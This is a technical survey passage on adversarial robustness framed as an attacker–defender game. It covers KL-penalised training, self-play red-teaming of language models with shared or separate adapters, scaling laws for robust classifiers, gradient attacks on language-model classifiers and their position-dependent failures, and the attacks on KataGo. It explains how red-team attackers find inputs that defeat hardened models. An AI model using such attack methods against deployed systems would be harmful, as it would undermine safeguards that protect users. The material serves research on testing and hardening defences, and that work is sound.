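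For two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that randomised ensembles offer no advantage if the regions labelled 1 by the defender's class are closed under union and intersection. This means that for any two classifiers in the class, the class also contains one that outputs 1 where either does and one that outputs 1 where both do. Linear classifiers don't meet this condition, since the union of two half-planes is usually not a half-plane. A neural network can combine two smaller networks in this way, but it has to be larger than either. Randomising between the smaller networks is therefore partly a substitute for size, because the defender runs only one of them on each input.

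The results of Pinot and colleagues don't contradict these theorems, because their attacker is penalised for its changes. CIFAR-10 also has ten labels, and the theorem about cut-offs doesn't hold for more than two. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data with several labels for which randomising significantly reduces the lowest achievable error, and identifies three structural conditions that the data must meet for randomising to help.

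A language model usually samples its answers, so its policy class already contains randomised policies. But repeated attempts soon defeat a randomised defender. Against an even mix of filters, five independent attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

A defender can remove this randomness by fixing it in advance. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a method that draws several copies of a randomised classifier once and then always takes their majority vote. The number of copies needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of options the attacker has, and the vote's error stays closely related to the original classifier's. The vote helps on inputs that the randomised classifier gets right more than half the time, so it would not help an even mix of two filters.

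### An option that exact responses never choose

Alternating exact best responses can miss the best defender even when the policy class contains it. For example, the defender in the two-filter game might also be able to refuse everything, which stops both attacks but incurs a loss of 0.3 because it turns away legitimate users.

| Defender | Payoff against attack 1 | Payoff against attack 2 | Exploitability without the refusal option | Exploitability with it |
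|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Even mix of filters | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Refuse everything | −0.3 | −0.3 | Not available | 0 |

The new option raises the value of the game from −0.5 to −0.3. A defender that always refuses scores −0.3 whatever the attacker does, and no defender can score higher against an even mix of attacks. But the exact best response to either single attack is still the matching filter, which scores 0.

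If the attacker uses attack 1 with probability $s$, filter 1's payoff is $-(1-s)$ and filter 2's is $-s$. Refusing is the best response only when $s$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the attacker commits to one attack each turn, refusing is never the best response, so players who alternate best responses keep cycling between the filters.

The double oracle algorithm does find the refusal option. Once both filters and both attacks are on its lists, it computes the equilibrium of that smaller game, in which the attacker plays each attack with equal probability. Refusing is the best response to that mixture, so the algorithm adds it to the defender's list. The opponent used in training therefore affects which policies a defender discovers, even if the defender's search is perfect, and a larger network would not have solved this problem.

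### The penalty for leaving a reference model

Training can also prevent the defender from learning good responses by penalising it for changing too much. La Malfa and colleagues adapt Self-RedTeam's training method and penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages, over the answers the defender gives, the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its probability under the reference policy.

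For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward for that answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The defender chooses probabilities $d(y)$ to maximise

$$F(d)=\sum_y d(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y d(y)\log\frac{d(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The solution comes from combining the two sums. Define

$$d^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

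Since $r(y)=\beta\log\big(Z\,d^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$, substituting this into $F$ gives

$$F(d)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y d(y)\log\frac{d(y)}{d^*(y)}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between $d$ and $d^*$, which is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The exact penalised best response is therefore $d^*$, which is the reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\text{penalty strength})$, rescaled to sum to 1.

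If an unsafe answer earns −1 and a safe one 0, the penalised best response multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by $e^{-1/\beta}$. The table shows how often it still gives one:

| Unsafe rate in the reference model | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.0005% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 11.9% | 0.0045% |
| 99% | 97.3% | 93.0% | 0.45% |

The bottom row matters most in an adversarial game, because the attacker looks for prompts on which the reference model is already weak. With a strength of 0.5, training reduces a 10% unsafe rate to 1.5%, but it barely changes the rate on a prompt where the reference model's rate is 99%.

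These figures also depend on the scale of the rewards. In MAGIC's scoring, a refusal and an unsafe answer to a harmful request differ by 3 points instead of 1. At that scale, a penalty strength of 0.5 would reduce a 10% unsafe rate to about 0.03%. Readers can infer little about safety from a penalty strength unless the developers also report the size of the rewards.

The defender can reach an exact best response in the penalised game and still fall short of one in the original game. In the 10% case with a strength of 0.5, a policy that is never unsafe loses no reward but incurs a penalty of 0.053. The best response in the penalised game loses 0.015 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.030, for a total loss of 0.045. Retraining with the same penalty would not improve on this response, although the policy that is never unsafe would earn 0.015 more in the original game.

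*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) limits the total change instead of applying a fixed penalty. A developer alters a model's outputs to make them less useful for training a copy, but must stay within a KL budget, averaged over prompts. When the budget is binding, the best response has the same exponential form, with the strength chosen to use up the budget exactly. In the 10% example, removing every unsafe answer takes a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.105. A budget of that size allows a perfectly safe defender, but no positive penalty strength does.

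The attacker's best response can take this form too. Xie and colleagues penalise their image attacker for moving away from a uniform choice among all allowed changes. The attacker's best response then gives each change a probability proportional to exp(L/λ), where L is the defender's loss under that change and λ is the penalty strength, so it spreads its attacks instead of using only the most damaging one.

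The formula for $d^*$ assumes that the defender can set the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A network shares its weights across prompts and may not be able to produce all these probabilities at once. Its penalised best response could then give more unsafe answers to some prompts than the table indicates.

### One network in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single network as attacker and defender, so a step that improves one player also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that this weakens the attack. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the shared network, $y_A$ the attacker's prompt, $y_D$ the defender's answer and $r$ the defender's reward. Write $g_D$ for the change in the weights that improves the defender's answers and $g_A$ for the change that improves the attacker's prompts. Training adds the two:

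$$g_D+g_A=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_A,y_D)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big)\Big]$$

When the defender resists an attack, $r$ is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the prompt less likely. When an attack succeeds, the update makes the prompt more likely and the answer less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that these changes conflict because they act on the same weights, and that training ends in a compromise where the network avoids prompts it already handles well instead of discovering stronger attacks. They call this self-consistency.

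Part of this behaviour would occur without sharing. An attacker with its own network also learns to drop prompts that fail. Sharing adds a side effect: a defender step of size $\eta$ also alters the attacker's prompts, which changes the attacker's expected reward by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_A,g_D\rangle$$

Improving the defender makes the attacker write worse prompts if this product is negative and better ones if it is positive. The product could be positive, for example, because knowing how attacks work helps the network both write and recognise them.

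La Malfa and colleagues use a similar expansion, but they define each player's reward as a function of all the shared weights. In a zero-sum game, the two rewards are then opposites, so any small step that helps the defender hurts the attacker. The attacker's reward also falls when a separate defender improves, so this expansion alone doesn't show that sharing weights is harmful. The gradient argument shows that the two roles can interfere, but the size and direction of the effect depend on the network and have to be measured.

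### Separate adapters on a frozen base

To remove the interference, La Malfa and colleagues freeze the original network and give each player its own low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable weights. Their method is called Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. For a frozen weight matrix $W$, the two players use

$$W_A=W+B_AC_A,\qquad W_D=W+B_DC_D$$

where $B$ and $C$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers, but a rank-16 adapter for it contains only 64,000. In the models that La Malfa and colleagues trained, the adapters amounted to between 0.9% and 3.3% of the parameters. The attacker's updates change only $B_A$ and $C_A$ and the defender's change only $B_D$ and $C_D$. The players still respond to each other's prompts and answers, but neither rewrites the other's weights.

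The adapters also restrict what each player can learn, because every change to $W$ must be low-rank. Attackers built on the 3-billion-parameter model sometimes left drafting instructions in their prompts, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to the adapters' limited capacity. Some training runs collapsed into nonsense, and the larger models needed careful tuning to avoid this.

There is also a reasonable case for sharing a network. Two full networks need more memory and computation, and La Malfa and colleagues accept that sharing makes training more stable and improves performance. Their benchmark results don't consistently favour separation either. With 3 billion parameters, the adapter-trained defender had a lower attack success rate than the shared one on all five measures. With 14 billion, the shared defender had the lower rate on four of the five.

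These comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing, because the shared network trained all its weights and the adapters trained only a small fraction. A fairer test would compare one shared adapter with two separate ones of the same total size. The adapter-trained attackers did succeed more often when the two methods played each other, which fits the argument that sharing weakens attacks. MAGIC trains all the weights of two separate networks, which avoids both restrictions but takes more computing resources.

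### How much capacity robustness requires

The data limit how accurate any image classifier can be under attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that zero error under attack is possible only if the two classes are separated by at least twice the largest change the attacker can make. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.031, two images with different labels must therefore differ by at least 0.062 in some pixel. If they are closer, the attacker can turn both into the same image, and no deterministic classifier can label both correctly.

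A network may also be too simple to reach the limit set by the data. Take the points at −1, 0 and 1 again, but let the attacker move each by at most 0.4. A classifier with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5 still gets every point right, but one with a single boundary must misclassify at least one of the outer groups, so its error is at least 25%. Mixing several one-boundary classifiers doesn't help, because each is wrong at least 25% of the time even without an attack. Longer training doesn't help either, so the class must allow a second boundary.

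With the earlier attack limit of 1, even unlimited capacity leaves an error of 50%. An observed error can therefore come from the data, the policy class or the search. A larger network may reduce the part due to the class, and longer training may reduce the part due to the search, but neither changes the minimum error set by the data.

Theory gives little guidance on how large a network has to be. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite proofs that, with two labels, an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the class includes essentially all possible classifiers. They caution that these results do not directly apply to classes such as linear classifiers or networks with a fixed number of layers. They also leave open how much more complex a deterministic classifier must be to replace a randomised one. Whether larger networks are more robust in practice therefore has to be tested by experiment.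 Changing the architecture does not guarantee robustness, since newly trained attackers could still beat a Go program built on a vision transformer.

### When a threshold is enough

A small policy class can contain the best response if that response has a simple shape. In the example from Roussillon and Loiseau, the bank's best policy flags a payment of $A$ with probability $1-G/A$, and the bank can carry it out with a single random cut-off. It draws a number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags every payment of at least $G/(1-U)$. The cut-off is below $2G$ half the time, so a payment of $2G$ has the required 50% chance of being flagged.

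The classifier flags payments above a cut-off and passes the rest. It can never flag the smaller of two payments and pass the larger, so it cannot label them in all four possible ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of items that it can label in every possible way, which here is 1. Roussillon and Loiseau find that a defender free to use any classifier would lose nothing by choosing from a class of dimension 1. They stress that there was no reason to expect this before solving the game.

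Thresholds also appear in the defence of computer networks. Suppose a defender believes an intrusion is under way with probability $b$. Stepping in incurs a loss of 0.3 because it interrupts legitimate users, and ignoring an intrusion incurs a loss of 1. Waiting has an expected loss of $b$, so the best response is to step in whenever $b$ is above 0.3. The decision depends only on $b$, however many alerts and log entries the defender used to estimate it.

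Real decisions are harder because waiting also brings more evidence. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, Hammar (2024) treats intrusion prevention as a stopping problem, in which the defender repeatedly decides whether to act or keep watching. Hammar proves structural properties of the best strategies and uses them to develop efficient algorithms, including ones that adjust thresholds. These algorithms learn far fewer parameters than a general neural network does, which makes an accurate best response easier to find.

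The defender still needs a good estimate of $b$, and a threshold is optimal only if the model of the attack is accurate. Hammar therefore builds a working replica of the target network, constructs the game from measurements of it, computes strategies in a simulation, and then tests them on the replica. Errors in the simplified game can show up in these tests as worse performance than the theory predicts.

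## Do longer training and larger models close the gap?

Training for longer can make an image classifier worse at resisting attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured the network's error rate on attacked images that it had not trained on. The error fell to 43.2% soon after the 100th pass through the training data, when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. By the end of training it had risen to 51.4%, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared in all four image collections they tried:

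| Images | Largest pixel change | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The error rose because the network had fitted the particular images in its training set, not because the attack was unfamiliar, since the test attack was of the same kind as the training attack. The checkpoint with 43.2% error has the same architecture as the final network, so it belongs to the same policy class. If the test attack is close to the worst possible one, the final network's exploitability is at least about 8 percentage points, and the later part of training increased it.

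Keeping the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training instead of the last one matched nearly all the progress that researchers had reported for newer training algorithms. Ordinary training reaches an error of 43.2% if it stops at the right time, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on attacked and unattacked images. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. They chose the best checkpoints using the test images, which makes the lowest errors look slightly better than they are, but with 10,000 test images this can't explain a difference of several points.

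Networks of other sizes overfitted too. Standard remedies, such as penalising large weights or altering the training images at random, did no better than stopping early. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a better network, and the results varied widely from one checkpoint to the next. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports no robust overfitting when the attacker may change pixels only slightly, but severe overfitting when the limit is larger. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows the same decline in a network trained against a ten-step attack and tested against a twenty-step one.

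### More computation for image classifiers

Researchers can avoid reusing the same images by generating new ones, which makes it possible to train larger networks for longer. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how much this helps. The networks had between 36 and 266 million parameters. Some trained for 100 passes and others for 400, against attacks of one to ten steps, with or without a million synthetic images. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, then tested each network. For the best network at each level of training computation $C$, they fitted

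$$\text{accuracy under attack (\%)}=50.86\times C^{0.01}$$

Ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023. A network at 60% would rise to only 61.4%.

Training details made a bigger difference than that. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a network with a published accuracy of 63.6%, using the same architecture and settings, but got 59.9% and could not find the cause. They ran each configuration only once, so their fit has no confidence intervals.

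Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more synthetic data. In the runs behind their scaling laws, the networks saw almost every image only once. With $N$ parameters, $D$ training images and synthetic images as good as real ones, their formula for the loss is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

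The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ come from fitting the formula to the training runs. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces $E$. Longer training helps here because it adds new images, whereas the networks that overfitted were trained on the same images many times.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training images. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about three times as large and train on about three times as many images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.7%. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. Their best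 network, which used more computation and 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.7%.

They predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Matching people on these images would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. This extrapolates very far, but they also found a reason to expect a limit. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. Assuming people would correctly classify every image that had not fooled it, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced what looked like a different object.

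Invalid images lower the value of the game, so better training could not remove the errors they cause. Excluding these images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, which still leaves many errors that people would not make. The human figures are rough, because the three participants were researchers on the project and the attack targeted the network rather than them.

The record has barely changed since. In April 2026, the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 73.71%, according to the public leaderboard RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the same network first in June. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best RobustBench result is 42.66%.

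These networks trained against a single kind of gradient attack, and AutoAttack combines several, so the improvement in the record is good evidence that networks have become better at defending against small pixel changes. But a network can score higher on AutoAttack without being any harder to beat, as happened with MeanSparse, an operation that developers add to a finished network. MeanSparse raised the record network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of about 2 points also turned into a small loss.

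### More rounds for language models

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied the same question across a much wider range of sizes. They used Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text, and the newer Qwen2.5 family. They replaced each model's output layer so that it chose between two labels instead of writing text. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

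The classifiers learned six tasks: deciding whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful, which was more harmless, whether two passwords matched, and which of two words was longer. Even the smallest models did well on most of these, which allowed a fair comparison between sizes. The attacker added meaningless text to an example that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model changed its answer. Attacks on classifiers are easy to score because no judge has to interpret the answer.

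Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, a gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on a task comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models did refuse harmful requests more reliably under attack, though Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had already been through safety training.

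Adversarial training proceeded in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples, using the current model as the target, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the original training data, with at most 800 from the pool. Favour attacks that are recent or that cause a high loss.
3. Train the model on these examples, save a checkpoint and repeat with a slightly stronger attack.

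The pool keeps past attacks in the training data, which should reduce forgetting. In the first five rounds, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unattacked examples usually stayed the same or improved.

When attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of a fixed set of attacked examples, the defender is also within 5 percentage points of a best response to that set. Longer training therefore brings these defenders, whatever their size, close to a best response to the attacks they face, but not necessarily to the best defence against every attacker.

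Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but each round took so much more computation that the total was higher. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it during training but did not increase it.

The attacker can also spend more. Its success rate $\rho$ rose smoothly with the computation $\kappa$ it used, both before and after adversarial training. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship as a straight line on suitable axes, which means that

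$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=10^{b}\,\kappa^{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and task. If $a$ were 1, an attacker with a success rate of 1% could reach 9% with ten times as much computation. A low success rate therefore describes the defender only together with the attacker's budget.

### When both sides double their computation

Howe and colleagues compare the two sides by asking how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. They plot this against the computation that the defender has spent on adversarial training, including the search for attacked examples. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope $s$ means that

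$$\text{attack computation needed}=k\times(\text{defence computation})^{s}$$

for some constant $k$. If the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs $2^{s}$ times as much as before to keep its 2% success rate. With a slope of 1, the attacker would have to double its spending too. On spam, the slope was below 1 for every size of model.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. When the defender doubles its computation, the attacker needs 1.41 times as much to restore its 2% success rate. If the attacker also doubles its computation, it will succeed more than 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original computation, while the attacker needs only 32 times its own.

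The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's computation grow, not their totals. The defender's computation covers all of training, which happens once, while the attacker's covers a single input, so attacking many inputs takes many times as much. A more efficient defence could also change the slope. Howe and colleagues point out that searching for attacked text during training takes a lot of computation. Other researchers use less by making the model robust to changes in its internal calculations.

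They also argue that larger models may eventually reverse the attacker's advantage. Each model size has its own line on the plot, and the lines for larger models tend to lie higher and further left, so an attacker generally needs more computation against a larger model given the same amount of computation for adversarial training. A developer can move to a higher line by increasing model size instead of continuing along the same one. If the pattern continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, even though the slope for each size stays below 1.

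Part of this shift arises because larger models take more computation to run, as with the risk-compute curves of Ehghaghi and colleagues. Howe and colleagues partly correct for this elsewhere by dividing the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the target. After this correction, larger models usually still took more computation to attack, though not on every task.

### How the defender's cost grows with size

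A later reanalysis of the same experiments, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, estimates what the reversal would require. It measures how much adversarial training a Pythia model needs before the gradient attack succeeds at most 10% of the time. The model must also stay below that limit at the next checkpoint tested and keep its accuracy on unattacked examples within 2 points of its starting level. Canale registered the method, the code and the rule for interpreting the result before looking at any outcomes, which prevents picking the analysis that gives the most striking answer.

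The main analysis covers eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each on the spam task. It fits the computation needed, $B$, as a power of the number of parameters $N$:

$$B=c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The estimated exponent is 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.78. The other tasks gave lower exponents:

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Defence computation for a model ten times as large |
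|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times as much |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times as much |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times as much |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times as much |

An exponent below 1 means that the computation needed for defence grows more slowly than model size. All Pythia models were pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining computation is proportional to their size. On spam, the adversarial training needed to reach the target fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The number of training examples needed also fell, in proportion to $N^{-0.42}$. These results agree with the finding that larger models need fewer rounds but more total computation.

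The exponent is relevant to the argument that larger models favour the defender, because the attacker's compute grows faster with model size than the defender's. Every attack in the analysis uses the same number of steps, and the compute per step is proportional to the size of the model. Attacking a model ten times as large therefore takes ten times as much compute, while on spam the defender needs only four times as much adversarial training to hold the attack's success rate to 10%.

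That comparison leaves out the computation needed to pretrain the larger model. Pretraining takes hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as the adversarial training, and both pretraining and the attack require computation in proportion to model size. If the developer had to count pretraining as part of the defence, the two sides' computation would grow at about the same rate. The reversal is therefore most plausible for developers who would have built the larger model anyway, though they also have to run it for every legitimate user.

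The estimate may be too low because Howe and colleagues did not train every size in the same way. To keep computation similar, they trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5. They strengthened the attack gradually over each model's training, so small models faced weak attacks for more rounds. Canale notes that this probably inflated the computation small models needed and made the exponent smaller. The four smallest models were trained in the same way, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the estimate is too low. Changing the target from 10% to 5% or 20% makes less difference, giving exponents of 0.58 and 0.47.

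### Attacks that were not part of training

Testing a defender on a different attack shows whether it has become harder to beat or has only learned to recognise its training attack. Howe and colleagues ran several such tests. Their main training attack was the gradient attack, with the added text at the end of the prompt.

| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, text at the end | The same attack with twice as many steps | Robustness carried over at every size |
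| Gradient attack, text at the end | Weaker attack that does not use gradients | Robustness carried over at every size |
| Gradient attack, text at the end | Gradient attack, text 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of their robustness; small ones improved slowly or stopped improving |
| Gradient attack, text at the end | Gradient attack, text at the start | Robustness did not reliably carry over at any size |
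| Random text | Gradient attack, text at the end | Small models improved from above 95% attack success to below 75%; large ones improved less |

The first two tests are evidence of a better defender, because the models resisted text that a stronger or different search had produced. But this evidence covers only attacks at the end of the prompt. The third test supports a wider claim for large models, whose learned defence still worked when the attack moved a short distance.

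Moving the text to the start defeated that protection, even though the attacker used the same method. The low success rates after many rounds therefore show that the defender responds well to attacks in one position, but an attacker who can choose another position can still exploit it. The offence-defence slopes have the same limit. When Howe and colleagues recalculated them for an unfamiliar attack, the defender gained even less from each doubling of its computation.

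Models trained only on random text are a clearer case of fitting the training attack. In Canale's reanalysis, none of them got the gradient attack's success rate down to 10%, on any of the four tasks or at any size tested. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. These models trained for up to 250 rounds, so too few rounds are unlikely to explain this. More likely, random text rarely included the inputs that a stronger attacker would find.

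Howe and colleagues interpret the tests at different positions as one trend, in which larger models cope with attacks further from those they trained on, so a still larger model might resist attack text at the start of the prompt. The results for text near the end fit that prediction, but the results from models up to 11.6 billion parameters don't directly support it. Howe and colleagues also tested the attack at the start with only one training run per model, because it takes much more computation than the others. Adding such attacks to the training pool would address the failure more directly than using a larger model, and would show whether the failure comes from the training data or from what the model can learn.

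## What happened when hardened Go programs met newly trained opponents?

Go programs trained to resist an attack have kept losing to new versions of it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, and attacked it again each time someone hardened it. The hardened programs nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against, but lost to attackers trained afterwards.

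### Why Go is a favourable test

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game is zero-sum and the rules determine the winner, so the payoff doesn't depend on a judge model that could be wrong. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, which gives it far fewer options than someone writing a prompt.

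Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) add in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs play far better than any human, whereas image classifiers and language models struggle to surpass people even on average. Resisting attacks also should not require worse play in ordinary games, because a perfect player would do well both in ordinary games and under attack.

The value of the game is also known. Count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let each player take black half the time. Either player could copy the other's policy and win half its games, so the value is 0.5. If an attacker wins a share $w$ of its games against defender $d$, then

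$$\text{exploitability}(d)\ge w-0.5$$

The most a defender can be exploitable by is 0.5, when it loses every game.

### The 2022 attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, measured KataGo's approximate exploitability by training a new player against a frozen copy of it. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights but could query its network on any position. It trained only on its own moves, not KataGo's, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Like the exploiter of Timbers and colleagues, it searched ahead before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the attacker's network started out random and would have lost almost every game against full-strength KataGo, it trained first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones that also searched more.

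The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the restricted program produced a very different strategy.

In the cyclic attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group in time, but it treats the ring as safe. It typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

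Visits are roughly the number of positions a program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the cyclic attacker won 97% of games against it. KataGo's exploitability at that setting was therefore at least 0.47. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and Tseng and colleagues later revised the figure to 10%.

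The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Wang and colleagues had reasons to expect otherwise. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, and Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that such cycles of who beats whom become rarer as players of real games become more skilled. The weakness is simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

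### Training on hand-built positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits.

Attackers that continued training against the hardened versions started winning again. The first attacker in this table continued from the original attacker, and the other two from the May 2023 attacker. "Added training" counts only the extra GPU-days.

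| KataGo version | Added training | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Between the last two versions, Wu added positions from the newest attacks to KataGo's training. The December attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. A different cyclic attacker, which builds a larger and more oblong ring, beat the updated program after only 293 more GPU-days of training.

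Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the attacker's win rate against this defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. The 8% appears to compare the 1,448 GPU-days spent fine-tuning from the original attacker to the last one with the roughly 18,400 spent training KataGo between the start of the hardening and May 2024. But fewer than 1% of KataGo's training games in that period started from the special positions, so nearly all of its compute went into ordinary self-play. The attackers therefore probably used a lot of compute compared with the part of KataGo's training aimed at stopping them.

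Another attacker exploited the rule against repeating earlier board positions, a weakness unrelated to rings. It led the December 2023 program to give up two stones in a position where the rule prevented the expected recapture. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success fell sharply above about 1,000. After Wu added examples to the program's training, the attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 version.

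### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-built positions only cover attacks that somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker:

1. Freeze the latest attacker and train the defender, with 18% of games against that attacker and 82% against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. Stop when its win rate levels off.
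2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker against it, until the attacker wins most games at a chosen search level or reaches its compute limit.
3. Repeat, for nine rounds in all.

The defender's training data still included games against the attacks from every earlier round. In each round, the defender quickly learned to beat the current attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Each defender usually beat all the earlier attackers too, and each attacker usually beat all the earlier defenders. Training therefore did not cycle as it does in the two-filter game.

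The ninth attacker trained after the defender had finished its last round. Tseng and colleagues also trained two separate attackers against the final defender, neither of which had played any of the first eight hardened defenders. All three used 600 visits:

| Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| First separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
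| First separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Second separate attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Second separate attacker | 4,096 | 5% |

The two separate attackers searched slightly more than the defender at 512 visits, but the extra search does not explain their success. When Tseng and colleagues cut these two and the two-stone attacker to 64 visits, the three still won between 55% and 91% of their games.

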